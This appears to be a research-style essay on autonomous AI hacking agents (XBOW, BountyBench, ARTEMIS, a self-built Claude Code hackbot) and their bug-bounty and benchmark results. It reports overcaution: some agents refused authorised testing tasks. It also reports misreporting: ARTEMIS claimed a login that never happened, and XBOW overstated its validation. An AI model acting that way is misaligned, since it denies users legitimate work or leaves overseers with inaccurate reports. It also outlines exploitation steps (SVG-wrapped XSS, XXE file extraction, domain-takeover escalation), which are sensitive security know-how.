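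XBOW had validators for both XSS and SQL injection, so their availability can't explain why the table lists 80 reflected XSS flaws and only one SQL injection. The SQL injection tests excluded applications without a database, and modern programming frameworks make SQL injection easier to avoid. SQL injection was also harder to prove, since an agent had to extract a planted canary record from the database, while XSS required only a script that ran. The table covers only the issues XBOW had reported, and the 650 in its backlog could have changed the proportions considerably.

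### Two cases: Apache Druid and Redmine

Apache Druid is a database for analysing large amounts of data. Part of it forwards requests to other Druid servers. It built the address for those requests by joining pieces of text, one of which came from the visitor, so the right input could change which server Druid contacted. XBOW had put a canary on an internal web server that only Druid could reach. An agent made Druid fetch the canary, which confirmed the flaw without anyone having to understand Druid. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-27888.

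Finding the authorization bypass in Redmine took more human work because XBOW's staff had to plant a canary by hand before the agent found a way past the permission checks. This is a harder kind of flaw than most of those in the table, but the method can't cover thousands of applications because someone has to study each one.

By February 2026 an XBOW agent could set up such a test for itself. XBOW (2026) describes an agent that opened two shopping carts as different customers, added an address to the first, and then requested that address using the second customer's access. The shop returned it. The agent had worked out without a planted canary that one customer shouldn't be able to read another's address. Many business rules are less obvious than this privacy rule.

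### BountyBench: finding, exploiting and repairing

The Docker Hub scan's miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the applications contained. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) instead tested agents on 40 known flaws, recreating 25 open-source systems as they were before the flaws were fixed. Bug bounty programs had paid between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. An agent had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without being told what it was, exploiting a flaw after reading the original bounty report, and repairing a flaw.

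To score the first task, the researchers ran the agent's exploit on the vulnerable system and on repaired versions. If the exploit worked on the vulnerable system and failed on at least one repaired version, the agent had found the flaw that the repair removed. This method works even for access-control flaws. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, users could delete projects that belonged to other organisations. An agent logged in as one user, deleted another user's project and confirmed that it was gone. The same steps failed after the researchers added the missing permission check.

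| Agent and model | Found | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40% | 45% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55% | 50% |
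| Custom agent, o3-high | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

The best agent found five of the 40 flaws, while an agent that had read the report could exploit as many as 27. So in early 2025, the main difficulty was knowing where to look. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents the general type of weakness, such as a missing authorization check, the combined value of the flaws that all eight agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

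XBOW's system gives itself that sort of hint. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) explains that the system sends each agent to one part of a site to look for one class of flaw. This division of labour probably accounts for some of the gap between BountyBench's low scores and XBOW's high ones. The number of attempts probably accounts for some of it too, since BountyBench's agents had three and XBOW's had 100 per goal in the Docker Hub scan.

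BountyBench may also understate what the agents found. It gave credit only for flaws that the researchers had added to the set and for exploits that damaged the running system, so an agent that found a different real flaw usually scored nothing. The two Codex agents also refused to act in 11% to 14% of cases on safety grounds. On the other hand, all the agents could read the source code, and some may have seen a published flaw in training, which could have raised their scores. Exposure in training can't account for most of the result, because flaws worth $7,920 of the $9,700 became public after the model's training data ended. Some of the systems are software libraries rather than websites, and an agent attacks these by calling their code directly.

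### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested people and agents on the same live network. It belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines, so web flaws were only some of the flaws they could find. Ten professionals received $2,000 each for about ten hours of work. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that starts other agents as needed and a module that tries to reproduce findings before submission. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

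Each valid finding earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity. It lost points if the tester confirmed the flaw but didn't exploit it. The table shows some of the results.

| Rank | Tester | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
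| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring. Its better version would have placed third on the number of valid findings alone, behind two professionals with 13 each. ARTEMIS also had a lower share of valid findings. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid (97%), compared with 82% for one version of ARTEMIS and 55% for the other. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server returned "200 OK", the standard code for success, but the server had only sent the login form again.

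Lin and colleagues put ARTEMIS's cost at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second used several models and cost $59 an hour, so it saved almost nothing at 2025 prices.

ARTEMIS missed a serious flaw because it couldn't operate graphical interfaces well. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a remote-control tool called TinyPilot. ARTEMIS looked at the same tool but submitted only minor configuration problems and moved on. Relying on the command line instead of a browser helped it with an old server management page, however. Modern browsers refused to open the page because its encryption was outdated, and the professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS reached the page and exploited it.

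Afterwards the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. Two were ordinary web flaws, a SQL injection on a login page and a stored XSS. With enough help it found all four, but it found neither web flaw when told only which machine to examine, and the SQL injection required the most detailed hint. Software can easily confirm both kinds of flaw, but a good validator wouldn't have solved the problem, because the agent first had to suspect the right input on the right page. It tended to submit something minor and move on.

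The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have stopped. Most professional tests last one to two weeks, so ten hours may have favoured an agent that can pursue several leads at once. The test compared only ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS, so the exact ranks could easily have been different.

### How much comes from the model

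Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 in five systems. It finished seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and fifteenth in CyAgent. It found nothing in the other two, because MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled at an early stage. The surrounding software accounted for these differences, but it mattered little on Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside the simpler CyAgent. Planning and note-keeping seem to matter much more in a long search across thousands of machines than in a puzzle with one target.

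XBOW instead changes the model and keeps the agent the same. By 2025 its agent had become too good at the 104 challenges for them to show differences between models, so the company built a harder set from flaws in open-source projects it had scanned. An agent gets 80 actions, such as running a command or a short program, to exploit each flaw.

XBOW's success rate on the harder set rose from 25% to 55% during spring 2025 as it adopted better models and began to mix them. Ziegler's method, which he calls an alloy, picks one of two models at random for each step of an attack. Neither model is told about the other, and each is shown the other's earlier steps as if they were its own. With two attempts per task, alloys of Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 68.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.5% for Sonnet alone and 57.2% for one attempt by each model. Since the number of attempts was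 the same, the gain came from combining the models' ideas within an attack. Mixing two models from the same company gave no such benefit. *Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, likewise found that different models detect different classes of flaw and that their combined findings far exceed those of any one model.

GPT-5 brought a larger improvement in August 2025. When de Moor and Ziegler replaced the Sonnet and Gemini alloy with it, the success rate rose from 55% to 79%. They also repeated the previous week's short run against live HackerOne targets, and the agent broke into nearly twice as many in the same time. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 had performed only about as well as its predecessor o3 and couldn't complete even the easy simulated network attacks unaided. XBOW's tools evidently helped the model use an ability it couldn't use well alone. OpenAI had warned in its report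 on the model that its test results were probably lower bounds, because better supporting software could raise them.

Ziegler's *GPT-5.5* (April 2026) reported the share of known flaws that each model missed when running in XBOW's agent. GPT-5 missed 40%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%, so replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 removed three-quarters of the misses. These figures can't be combined with those from the previous August into one trend, because GPT-5 found 79% of the flaws then and only 60% in April. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 found so many of the flaws that Ziegler declared that version of the test no longer useful. Government testers had the same problem by July, when Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified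 process for measuring frontier models.

The agent's 10% miss rate applies only to the flaws in XBOW's test set, not to all flaws on a website. XBOW builds its tests from vulnerabilities that someone has already discovered, some of them with its own agents. The set therefore excludes flaws that nobody has noticed, which are likely to be harder to find. Ziegler also notes that every flaw in the web set is visible in the application's code, whereas many real ones arise from how a company has configured or combined its software.

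Ziegler used that property to compare reading code with attacking a running site. In May 2026, he found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 in XBOW's agent, and 55% fewer when both could read the code. Mythos Preview did worse without the live site than without the code, even though the code alone was enough to reveal every flaw. Losing the live site lowered other models' performance even more. An agent can correct wrong guesses by sending requests and reading the replies, and it can hardly build a working exploit without doing so.

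The strongest model isn't always the best one to run. At equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview did worse than other models on XBOW's tests because a cheaper model could make more attempts. Until early 2026, this approach hadn't worked with the cheapest models, which failed to stay on task during long jobs. Ziegler said in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that it worked by the middle of the year, and that models such as Z.ai's openly downloadable GLM-5.2 could overtake a frontier model if given more time. He thought cost alone already gave attackers a reason to choose them.

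## XBOW's record on HackerOne in 2024 and 2025

In the Docker Hub scan, XBOW's agents could read the source code of the applications they attacked, and those applications were mostly smaller and simpler than a large company's live systems. XBOW recalls in its account of reaching the top of the US leaderboard that outsiders therefore asked how the system would do without that help. HackerOne's bug bounty programs offered thousands of live targets, no source code and judges who didn't work for XBOW.

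### From 11th place to first

XBOW first tried bounty hunting in late 2024, as a sideline while still developing its system. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, Prins quotes XBOW's early results as 65 reports since September, 20 of them critical, and 11th place in the US. The quotation doesn't give the period the ranking covers, which matters because a quarterly rank takes far fewer points than the same all-time rank.

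On June 24, 2025, XBOW announced that it ranked first in the US on HackerOne. By then it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Its severity counts cover 885 reports from the previous 90 days, more than four-fifths of the total.

XBOW's first place also covered a short period. A reader in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the site frontpage, found it on the US board for the second quarter of 2025. Jacobs reports in *AI tool Xbow becomes first non-human to top ethical hacker leaderboard* that XBOW scored nearly 25% more than the closest human. XBOW was surprised to come first, because it had no untriaged reports from earlier quarters that could still earn points.

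XBOW ran its system live against HackerOne targets at the Black Hat conference in August. The system found dozens of flaws and produced a working demonstration of each, according to *Black Hat & DEF CON* (Waisman, 2025). On August 18, Waisman announced that XBOW had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and would stop pursuing rank. He considered it proven that an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and thought customers would gain most from testing software before its release. XBOW would continue to use HackerOne to test experimental features.

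### How XBOW chose its targets

HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than XBOW could afford to attack. The company built separate software to choose among them:

1. Language models read each program's scope and rules, with some manual correction.
2. The software expanded the listed domains into their subdomains, such as shop.example.com.
3. It scored each site on signs such as its appearance, its login forms, its underlying technology, its redirects and error codes, how many addresses an outsider could reach, and whether a web firewall protected it.
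4. It grouped near-identical sites, so that agents could concentrate on distinct ones.

The last step saved a lot of work because large companies often keep many copies of a site for testing, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in the others. XBOW compared the sites' content with SimHash, which reduces a document to a short fingerprint and gives similar documents similar fingerprints. It also compared screenshots in much the same way, which could catch copies that looked alike but differed in their code.

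The first step caused the most trouble. One program removed XBOW because its rules prohibited "automatic scanners". XBOW described this as one of "a few hiccups" in reading the policies. HackerOne allowed hackbots at the time, but only if they followed each program's rules. Some Hacker News readers thought the problem went further, and one argued that a ban on automated tools still applies when a person reviews the report before sending it.

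A hunter can raise its score by choosing better targets, without hacking any better. Two equally skilled systems would get different results if one searched neglected sites and the other searched sites that experts had already covered. The leaderboard therefore reflected both XBOW's choice of targets and its agents' ability to attack them. Human hunters also choose their targets, but few can assess a whole platform.

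### Where people took part

XBOW's announcement describes the system as needing "no human input", which is roughly accurate for the attack itself. De Moor told CyberScoop that someone gives the system a web address, and perhaps login details or other settings, and it then works alone until it reports its exploits.

People did more before and after the attack. They helped interpret the programs' rules, and engineers stepped in when the system struggled with a type of task. Each task had a time budget, and de Moor regarded more than 100 attempts as a sign that the model needed adjusting. XBOW's security team reviewed every finding before submitting it, as HackerOne required.

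That review makes the system's own accuracy hard to judge. XBOW's security staff include Diego Jurado, one of the world's top bug bounty hunters according to XBOW's *AI Hacking Agent and Human in the Loop with Diego Jurado*, so the team could recognise a weak report. A reader on Hacker News asked how many findings the team had reviewed to produce about 1,000 submissions, and what share of those findings were real. XBOW's account of its record gives neither number. The outcomes below therefore reflect the combined work of the system and its reviewers.

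### What became of about 1,060 reports

XBOW published the outcomes in June 2025. The categories add up to 1,044, about 16 fewer than the total it gave.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of the 1,044 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12.5% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29.0% |
| New | 33 | 3.2% |
| Pending review by the program | 125 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 19.9% |
| Informative | 209 | 20.0% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3.4% |

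Programs had decided on 886 reports and accepted 433 of them, counting both resolved and triaged reports as accepted. Another 158 were new or pending. The validity rate depends on which other reports are included in the calculation.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all listed reports | 433/1,044 | 41% |
| Accepted, out of decided reports | 433/886 | 49% |
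| Accepted, out of decided reports without duplicates | 433/678 | 64% |
| Accepted plus duplicates, out of decided reports | 641/886 | 72% |

The 72% is the best estimate of how often XBOW's reports described a real flaw, though it is slightly too high if any of the 208 duplicates repeated an invalid report. The 49% is more relevant to program owners, who gain little from duplicates. Both figures are well above HackerOne's 2015 average of 19%.

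These numbers contradict XBOW's summary in the same announcement, which states that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" and triaged as a real, actionable issue. 158 reports had no decision yet, and 245 had been closed as informative or not applicable. The announcement also refers to "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", although XBOW had submitted only about 1,060 reports.

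Dolan-Gavitt defended the record in the Hacker News discussion. He said all the reported vulnerabilities were real and every report came with executable proof. He attributed many of the rejections to program policies, such as those excluding cache poisoning, and pointed out that a hunter can't prevent someone else from reporting the same flaw at the same time.

This defence is plausible for invented flaws. Only 36 reports, or 4% of those decided, were marked not applicable, and XBOW had closed most of those itself. This fits Jurado's statement that the company prioritised avoiding false positives over finding more flaws. The 4% rate is also within the 0 to 10% false positive range that de Moor gave for the system, although reviewers had already filtered the reports.

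But the defence doesn't excuse the informative reports. If a program's policy excluded cache poisoning, XBOW could have known this before submitting, since its software had read the policy. Many of the 209 informative reports seem to have come from failing to apply the rules rather than failing to find flaws, and they still took up the programs' time.

Results also differed greatly between programs. A reader counted 22 of 24 closed reports as valid for Walt Disney, but only 3 of 43 for AT&T. Other readers noted that Disney's program covered more sites and paid no bounties, while AT&T paid up to $5,000 and excluded many more kinds of report. Competition for the bounties may have produced more duplicates at AT&T, but the counts combine duplicates with other rejections. Given this gap, an overall validity rate is a poor predictor of the results for a particular program.

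If programs had accepted all 158 pending reports, the accepted share of all listed reports would have risen from 41% to 57%. The 303 triaged reports were also provisional, since some could still be closed with a different status.

Waisman's August announcement gives the new ranking but no updated outcomes, so the best available figure for flaws that companies had dealt with is about 130, or 12% of all reports.

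### How serious the flaws were

For the 90 days before the announcement, XBOW gave the severity of its reports as classified by program owners.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 54 | 6% |
| High | 242 | 27% |
| Medium | 524 | 59% |
| Low | 65 | 7% |

These 885 ratings can't all belong to confirmed flaws, because only 641 reports in XBOW's entire record were resolved, triaged or duplicates. At least 244 of the ratings must belong to reports that were undecided, closed as informative or not applicable, or missing from the outcome list. Some of the 54 critical reports may be among them, so the table is a better record of XBOW's submissions than of the flaws it found.

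Prins thought XBOW's results reflected a focus on low- to medium-severity flaws. He compared it to hunters who earn their living from many small bugs rather than a few critical ones, and said such tools excel in volume but not yet in "business impact". As evidence, CyberScoop cites a "reputation score of around 17". This is almost certainly XBOW's Impact, its average points per bounty, because 433 accepted reports would bring thousands of reputation points. On Impact's 50-point scale, 17 suggests that XBOW's bounties were usually modest by the standards of the programs that paid them.

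The severity table mostly supports Prins, since two-thirds of the ratings were medium or low. But only 7% were low and a third were high or critical, so XBOW wasn't just reporting trivial flaws. The share of critical reports fell as the volume grew, from 20 of the first 65 (31%) to 6% in spring 2025. Part of that drop may come from how the company counted, because it's unclear who judged the early reports critical.

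### The kinds of flaw

XBOW says its findings include remote code execution, SQL injection, XXE, path traversal, SSRF, XSS, cache poisoning, exposed secrets and other information leaks, but it doesn't give a count for each class. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that there were "definitely a lot of XSS", which he attributed to how common XSS is.

The list supports Casey Ellis's criticism that such systems find flaws that software can easily confirm. Software can confirm flaws in each of the first seven classes without the site owner's help. Business logic flaws are missing from the list, and de Moor acknowledged this weakness. He told The Star (*One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, 2025) that on a medical website, the system needed an explicit rule that prescriptions are private. It wouldn't infer that a pharmacist may see many patients' prescriptions but one patient may not see another's.

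Amélie Koran, who has worked on cybersecurity for Walmart and the US government, reached a similar view from the badges on XBOW's HackerOne profile. The badges covered data leaks, XML flaws, XSS, command injection and access control, which she called "surface material". De Moor disagreed and promised examples of more complex bugs. The cases XBOW published that summer show that some flaws are easy to confirm but take persistence to find.

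### GlobalProtect

The best-documented case is an XSS flaw in GlobalProtect, software from the security company Palo Alto Networks that connects employees to their company's network. *Breaking the Shield* (Muñoz, 2025) reconstructs the search from the agent's log. XBOW had told the agent to look for XSS on a site in a HackerOne program. The site turned out to be a GlobalProtect login page.

The agent first tried to influence the script on the login page and failed. It then listed other addresses that GlobalProtect installations usually have, many of which it apparently knew from the model's training data. One returned a short message that no configuration was available. Muñoz admits he would probably have taken this for a fixed reply and moved on.

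Instead, the agent sent the page a long list of input names that VPN software might accept. One of them, a field for a login cookie, came back in the response unchanged. This suggested a possible XSS, but the response was in XML, where the usual test scripts don't run. After several failures, the agent wrapped its script in SVG, an XML-based image format that can contain scripts, and the browser ran it.

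The agent then found the same mistake in a second field and at a second address. Palo Alto Networks responded with a firewall rule to block the attack while customers waited for a permanent fix. When XBOW retested the flaw, it found a way past the rule within minutes. The company seems to have needed several attempts to block the attack. Its advisory, *CVE-2025-0133*, credits XBOW with the discovery and recommends a third version of the firewall rules, which covers "additional exploit variants".

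XBOW estimated that the flaw affected more than 2,000 hosts. An attacker could use it to run a script in the browser of a logged-in employee, or to show a fake login page that appeared to come from the company. But Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS* rates its severity as 2, or low. An attacker has to lure the victim into taking part, and the flaw doesn't expose data in the product or make the product unavailable.

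The agent did good investigative work on a widely used security product without source code. The flaw's low rating still fits Prins's description.

### Akamai CloudTest and repeated flaws

A second case involved CloudTest, a program from the internet company Akamai that tests how websites cope with heavy traffic. XBOW's *CVE-2025-49493* explains that CloudTest was a promising target because a search engine for internet-connected systems showed many installations, several run by companies with bug bounty programs.

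The agent found a part of CloudTest that accepted XML messages and tested it for XXE. An error message showed that the server had tried to open one of its own system files, which confirmed the flaw but didn't expose the contents of a useful file. Two methods of extracting a file's contents failed. The agent then got CloudTest to contact a server that XBOW controlled, which proved that CloudTest would follow instructions stored elsewhere. The agent combined such instructions with a deliberate error to make CloudTest print the server's list of user accounts in an error message.

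XBOW called the flaw critical, but *CVE-2025-49493* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), scores it 5.8 out of 10, or medium. XBOW conceded that the flaw wasn't complex to exploit. Akamai fixed it across all installations by switching off the XML feature that made it possible.

In July, XBOW published another widespread flaw, an XSS in Aura, Salesforce's set of building blocks for websites. The flaws XBOW published may not be its best finds, since it needed approval from affected companies before publishing, according to Dolan-Gavitt.

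All three flaws were in products that many organisations use, so some of the 1,060 reports may describe the same flaw. A hunter that discovers one flaw in GlobalProtect can report it to every program whose organisation runs an affected version. Some programs will accept the report, while others will close it because they exclude third-party software. XBOW notified affected CloudTest customers as well as Akamai. It hasn't said how many distinct flaws its reports cover, so the 433 accepted reports could represent considerably fewer discoveries.

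### Unpaid programs, bounties and computing costs

Critics also objected that XBOW had earned much of its reputation in unpaid VDPs, where it faced less competition. XBOW's figures partly confirm this. XBOW says most of its 303 triaged reports went to VDPs that had acknowledged the flaw but not resolved it. That is at least 152 reports, or 35% of the 433 that programs accepted. The VDP share could be much higher, because XBOW doesn't say how many of its 130 resolved reports went to unpaid programs.

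The bounties suggest that VDPs accepted a higher share of the reports. According to *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, XBOW's profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since it created the account in February 2024. If only 152 accepted reports had gone to VDPs, the other 281 would have earned less than $142 each on average. That is possible, but VDPs probably accepted many more than 152. The total could also be low partly because some bounties hadn't been paid, or because the profile didn't show payments from invitation-only programs.

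The same article argues that $40,000 is impressive for a hobbyist but well below what professional bounty hunters earn. It also notes that XBOW never claimed to lead in earnings. The company correctly claimed first place by reputation, but it is a mistake to read a reputation ranking as a list of the most successful or best-paid hackers.

De Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties so far came to less than the cost of running the system, which he described as "quite compute intensive and not cheap". Many payments were still outstanding, though, and he expected the cost to fall. He didn't say what the cost was, so the loss per accepted report is unknown.

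XBOW had other reasons to accept that loss. The attacks produced records it could use to improve its models, and Jurado described HackerOne as a large-scale training ground. In XBOW's *Finding Large Bounties with Large Language Models*, Waisman likewise says the company chose bug bounties to improve the system on thousands of live applications while proving that it worked. The publicity was valuable too. XBOW announced its first place and $75 million in new funding on the same day. An independent hacker who had to live on bounties couldn't have justified the same spending in mid-2025.

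### What first place measured

De Moor (2025) described XBOW as "outperforming every human participant" in the funding announcement, *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights*, and claimed it surpassed top-tier human hackers. Several people interviewed by CyberScoop thought it unfair to compare a company's tool with individuals. Prins agreed that XBOW had several people and venture funding behind it. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals on its leaderboards.

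The scoring rules are a more basic problem for de Moor's claim. An accepted report earns 7 points and only a bounty adds more, so in a VDP, which pays no bounties, a critical flaw earns no more than a low-severity one. XBOW's 433 accepted reports were worth 3,031 points before any bounties, and its 209 informative reports did not lower its score. A specialist in difficult flaws would have needed 54 reports with top-tier bounties, at 57 points each, to pass that total.

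One Hacker News reader doubted that XBOW was the best bug hunter in the US but still considered the result important, because the internet has many simple flaws that experts don't want to spend time on and consulting firms can't fully cover. A tool that finds such flaws cheaply and with few false positives would be useful even if it never matched a leading expert. By mid-2025 XBOW had few false positives, at least after human review, but it wasn't yet cheap.

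## What independent hackers found with their own agents in 2026

In July 2026, bug bounty hunters Joseph Thacker (rez0) and JD (xssdoctor), who works full time as a cardiologist, reported that a hackbot they had built themselves had found 126 vulnerabilities in five months, including serious ones. XBOW had reached first place a year earlier with venture funding and a security team, but its bounties didn't cover its computing costs. Unlike XBOW, Thacker and JD also described what went wrong and how many of their system's raw findings were false.

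### How the hackbot works

The hackbot runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Thacker and JD had each spent about a year writing "skills" for it, which are instructions the agent loads for a particular job. Thacker's skills covered reconnaissance (finding sites and pages that other hunters overlook) and server-side flaws such as IDOR, while JD's covered close analysis of a site's JavaScript. At first the skills only sped up their own work, but with version 4.6 of Claude the agents began to find bugs independently. The pair combined the skills in a cloud system that worked through a list of bug bounty targets one by one.

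They had a first version running within three hours. Eight hours later, it had used a quarter of their tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and filled a dashboard with mostly worthless reports. One described an XSS that users could run only against themselves, and another reported a "critical" remote code execution that turned out to be nonsense.

The same skills had found real bugs when the pair ran them on their own computers, but there the two men had steered the agent throughout, pulling it away from dull pages or telling it to look at a response again. A hunter who credits a bug to an agent may therefore be leaving out a lot of human help.

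Thacker and JD began sending the logs of every session to a chat channel, where they could read each command and conclusion. They found that the agent gave up too soon. It spent about 20 minutes on a target, accepted the first plausible explanation for what it saw, and reported that it was done.

They fixed this with a "Ralph loop", a technique from AI coding in which the agent finishes a task, assesses the result, writes itself follow-up tasks and starts again. The hackbot now spent hours on a target and revisited its own conclusions. Sometimes one agent dismissed a flaw and another proved three rounds later that it was exploitable.

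The loop had no good way to stop, so it wasted hours and a lot of tokens on sites with little to attack. The pair added an orchestrator, a separate agent that watches the worker and judges the target. It drops weak targets and urges the worker to keep going on promising ones, with messages such as "there is definitely a bug here. find it!" Such messages probably also produce some false positives, since they imply that finding nothing is the wrong answer.

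After a few weeks, about 80% of the hackbot's findings were false positives. Thacker and JD then added a validation bot whose only task was to disprove findings, and the rate fell to about 60%. If the hackbot had produced 100 findings, 20 of them real, a validator that kept all 20 would have had to remove 50 of the 80 false ones to reach 60%. A real finding would then have been about 2.7 times as likely to pass as a false one, compared with only 1.2 times in Moutesidis's test of model review. A person still had to read about five findings to get two real ones.

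### Staying logged in

Thacker and JD say that keeping the hackbot logged in improved their findings more than any better model or skill did. Without an account, it mostly found duplicates and informative issues. Most IDORs can't be found without logging in, because a tester needs an account to try to reach someone else's data.

Logging in once is easy, but many sites end sessions quickly or try to block automated logins. At one point the hackbot used 80% of its tokens to log in. The pair then gave logins to a separate agent that keeps sessions alive and passes them to the hacking agents. Critical findings became much more common after that.

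PentesterLab (2026) concluded that most of the work lies outside the model, in logging, persistence, authentication, target selection and validation. This qualifies Thacker's earlier claim, in *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty* (February 2026), that anyone could build a hackbot by giving Claude Code some skills. His own first version was built roughly that way and produced noise.

### What became of the 126 findings

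The findings went to HackerOne programs, to Google's own bounty program and directly to affected companies.

| Outcome | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, resolved, triaged or in review | 77 | 61% |
| Duplicate | 35 | 28% |
| Informative or not applicable | 14 | 11% |

Thacker and JD add the first two rows and call those 112 findings, or 89%, "confirmed real", but the first row includes reports that were still in review. They don't say how many, so the share of decided reports that were confirmed is unknown.

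By the same count, XBOW's 2025 reports come to about 77%. The hackbot's figure is higher because programs closed fewer of its reports as informative or not applicable, 11% compared with 23% for XBOW. Without duplicates, the two records are close, with 61% of the hackbot's reports and 57% of XBOW's either accepted or still undecided.

The 89% also can't be the accuracy of the hackbot alone. At a 60% false positive rate, 112 real findings would have come with about 168 false ones, yet only 14 submitted reports were closed as informative or not applicable. Unless the rate later fell sharply, Thacker and JD must have discarded most of the false findings themselves. They describe pointing the hackbot at a target and walking away, which may be how they run the search, but they can't have left the reporting to it.

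They list 49 of the findings as critical and 39 as high, together 70% of the total, compared with a third of XBOW's. Part of the difference comes from what each chose to submit. Some ratings were also provisional, since the published list includes two "critical" reports with the status *new* and another that was out of scope. But several critical findings earned bounties of $5,000 or more, so programs evidently agreed that some were serious.

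### Two of the findings

The most elaborate finding was in a Google portal for managing partner companies. The pair found the portal through a key to a Google service that Thacker had collected during earlier research. Outsiders could create accounts without verifying their email address, and the portal exposed its list of partner organisations. Some partners' web domains had expired. The pair registered one of these domains, used it to join as that partner and gained administrator rights for that organisation.

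Claude Code found the last step while testing with two partner administrator accounts. One could promote the other to administrator for all of Google's partners. The promoted account could see about 60,000 users and manage every organisation.

People supplied the starting point, bought the domain and set up accounts along the way. In the write-up, only the final escalation is clearly the agent's work, though the agent may have done more. This was a good joint attack, but it isn't evidence that the agent could have carried out the whole chain alone.

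The second case was much simpler. The money-transfer company Western Union had a customer-data service that answered requests without a login. Thacker and JD found a reference to it in the JavaScript that the company's website sends to every visitor. The service returned names and contact details, and in some cases dates of birth or identity document numbers. Thacker confirmed the flaw by retrieving his own record. It is unclear from the account whether a person or an agent noticed the reference.

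Western Union's flaw took almost no hacking once someone had found the service. Finding it meant reading a large amount of code that most people would skip. AI agents are well suited to this because tedium doesn't make them skip code.

### From XSS to access control

Thacker and JD describe 51 of the hackbot's 126 findings individually. The counts below group those 51 by main flaw, though a few would fit more than one row.

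| Main flaw | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control, including IDOR | 20 | 39% |
| Missing authentication | 16 | 31% |
| Flaws in login, registration or access granted to other software | 5 | 10% |
| Secrets or private data in public files | 3 | 6% |
| XSS | 3 | 6% |
| SSRF | 2 | 4% |
| Other | 2 | 4% |

Access control and missing authentication account for 36 of the 51. XBOW never published counts by vulnerability class for HackerOne, but XSS made up 52% of the flaws in its Docker Hub scan, which had no automatic check for access control.

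Two security companies that ran their own agents on HackerOne in 2026 both found far more access control and authentication flaws than XSS. Shinobi (2026) lists 161 vulnerabilities, of which 113 (70%) were IDORs, missing permission checks or ways around a login, and six were XSS. FireCompass (2026) classified 161 findings, with 48 under broken access control and 28 under authentication, together 47% of the total. Another 13 were injection flaws, including XSS and SQL injection.

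In 2025, many experts would have expected the opposite. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's summary, HackerOne's view that year was that hackbots could find surface-level flaws such as XSS, while deeper ones still required human creativity. De Moor had to tell XBOW's system that prescriptions were private.

Better models and access to accounts each explain part of the change. Many of these flaws also require less understanding of the application than the 2025 argument assumed. A model can recognise that data is private without knowing how the business works, for example when a service gives strangers a customer's address or identity number, or lets one merchant read another's invoices. A model can also make this judgment when it checks a finding, unlike a validator written in ordinary code.

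Business logic flaws in the narrower sense are still uncommon in these records, making up 17 of Shinobi's 161 vulnerabilities and six of FireCompass's. Shinobi argues that AI is more than capable of finding them when it has the right context and tools. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in a November 2026 interview that people still had an advantage in finding such flaws, for example ways of abusing a refund process or bypassing an approval (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). She declined to predict how long the advantage would last. HackerOne sells access to human hackers, so it has an interest in that view, but the low counts are consistent with it.

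### Results from other operators

FireCompass published the most complete record of any operator in 2026. Its agent submitted 150 reports to HackerOne in the second quarter, after a person checked each one.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4.0% |
| Triaged | 13 | 8.7% |
| New or pending | 18 | 12.0% |
| Duplicate | 58 | 38.7% |
| Informative | 49 | 32.7% |
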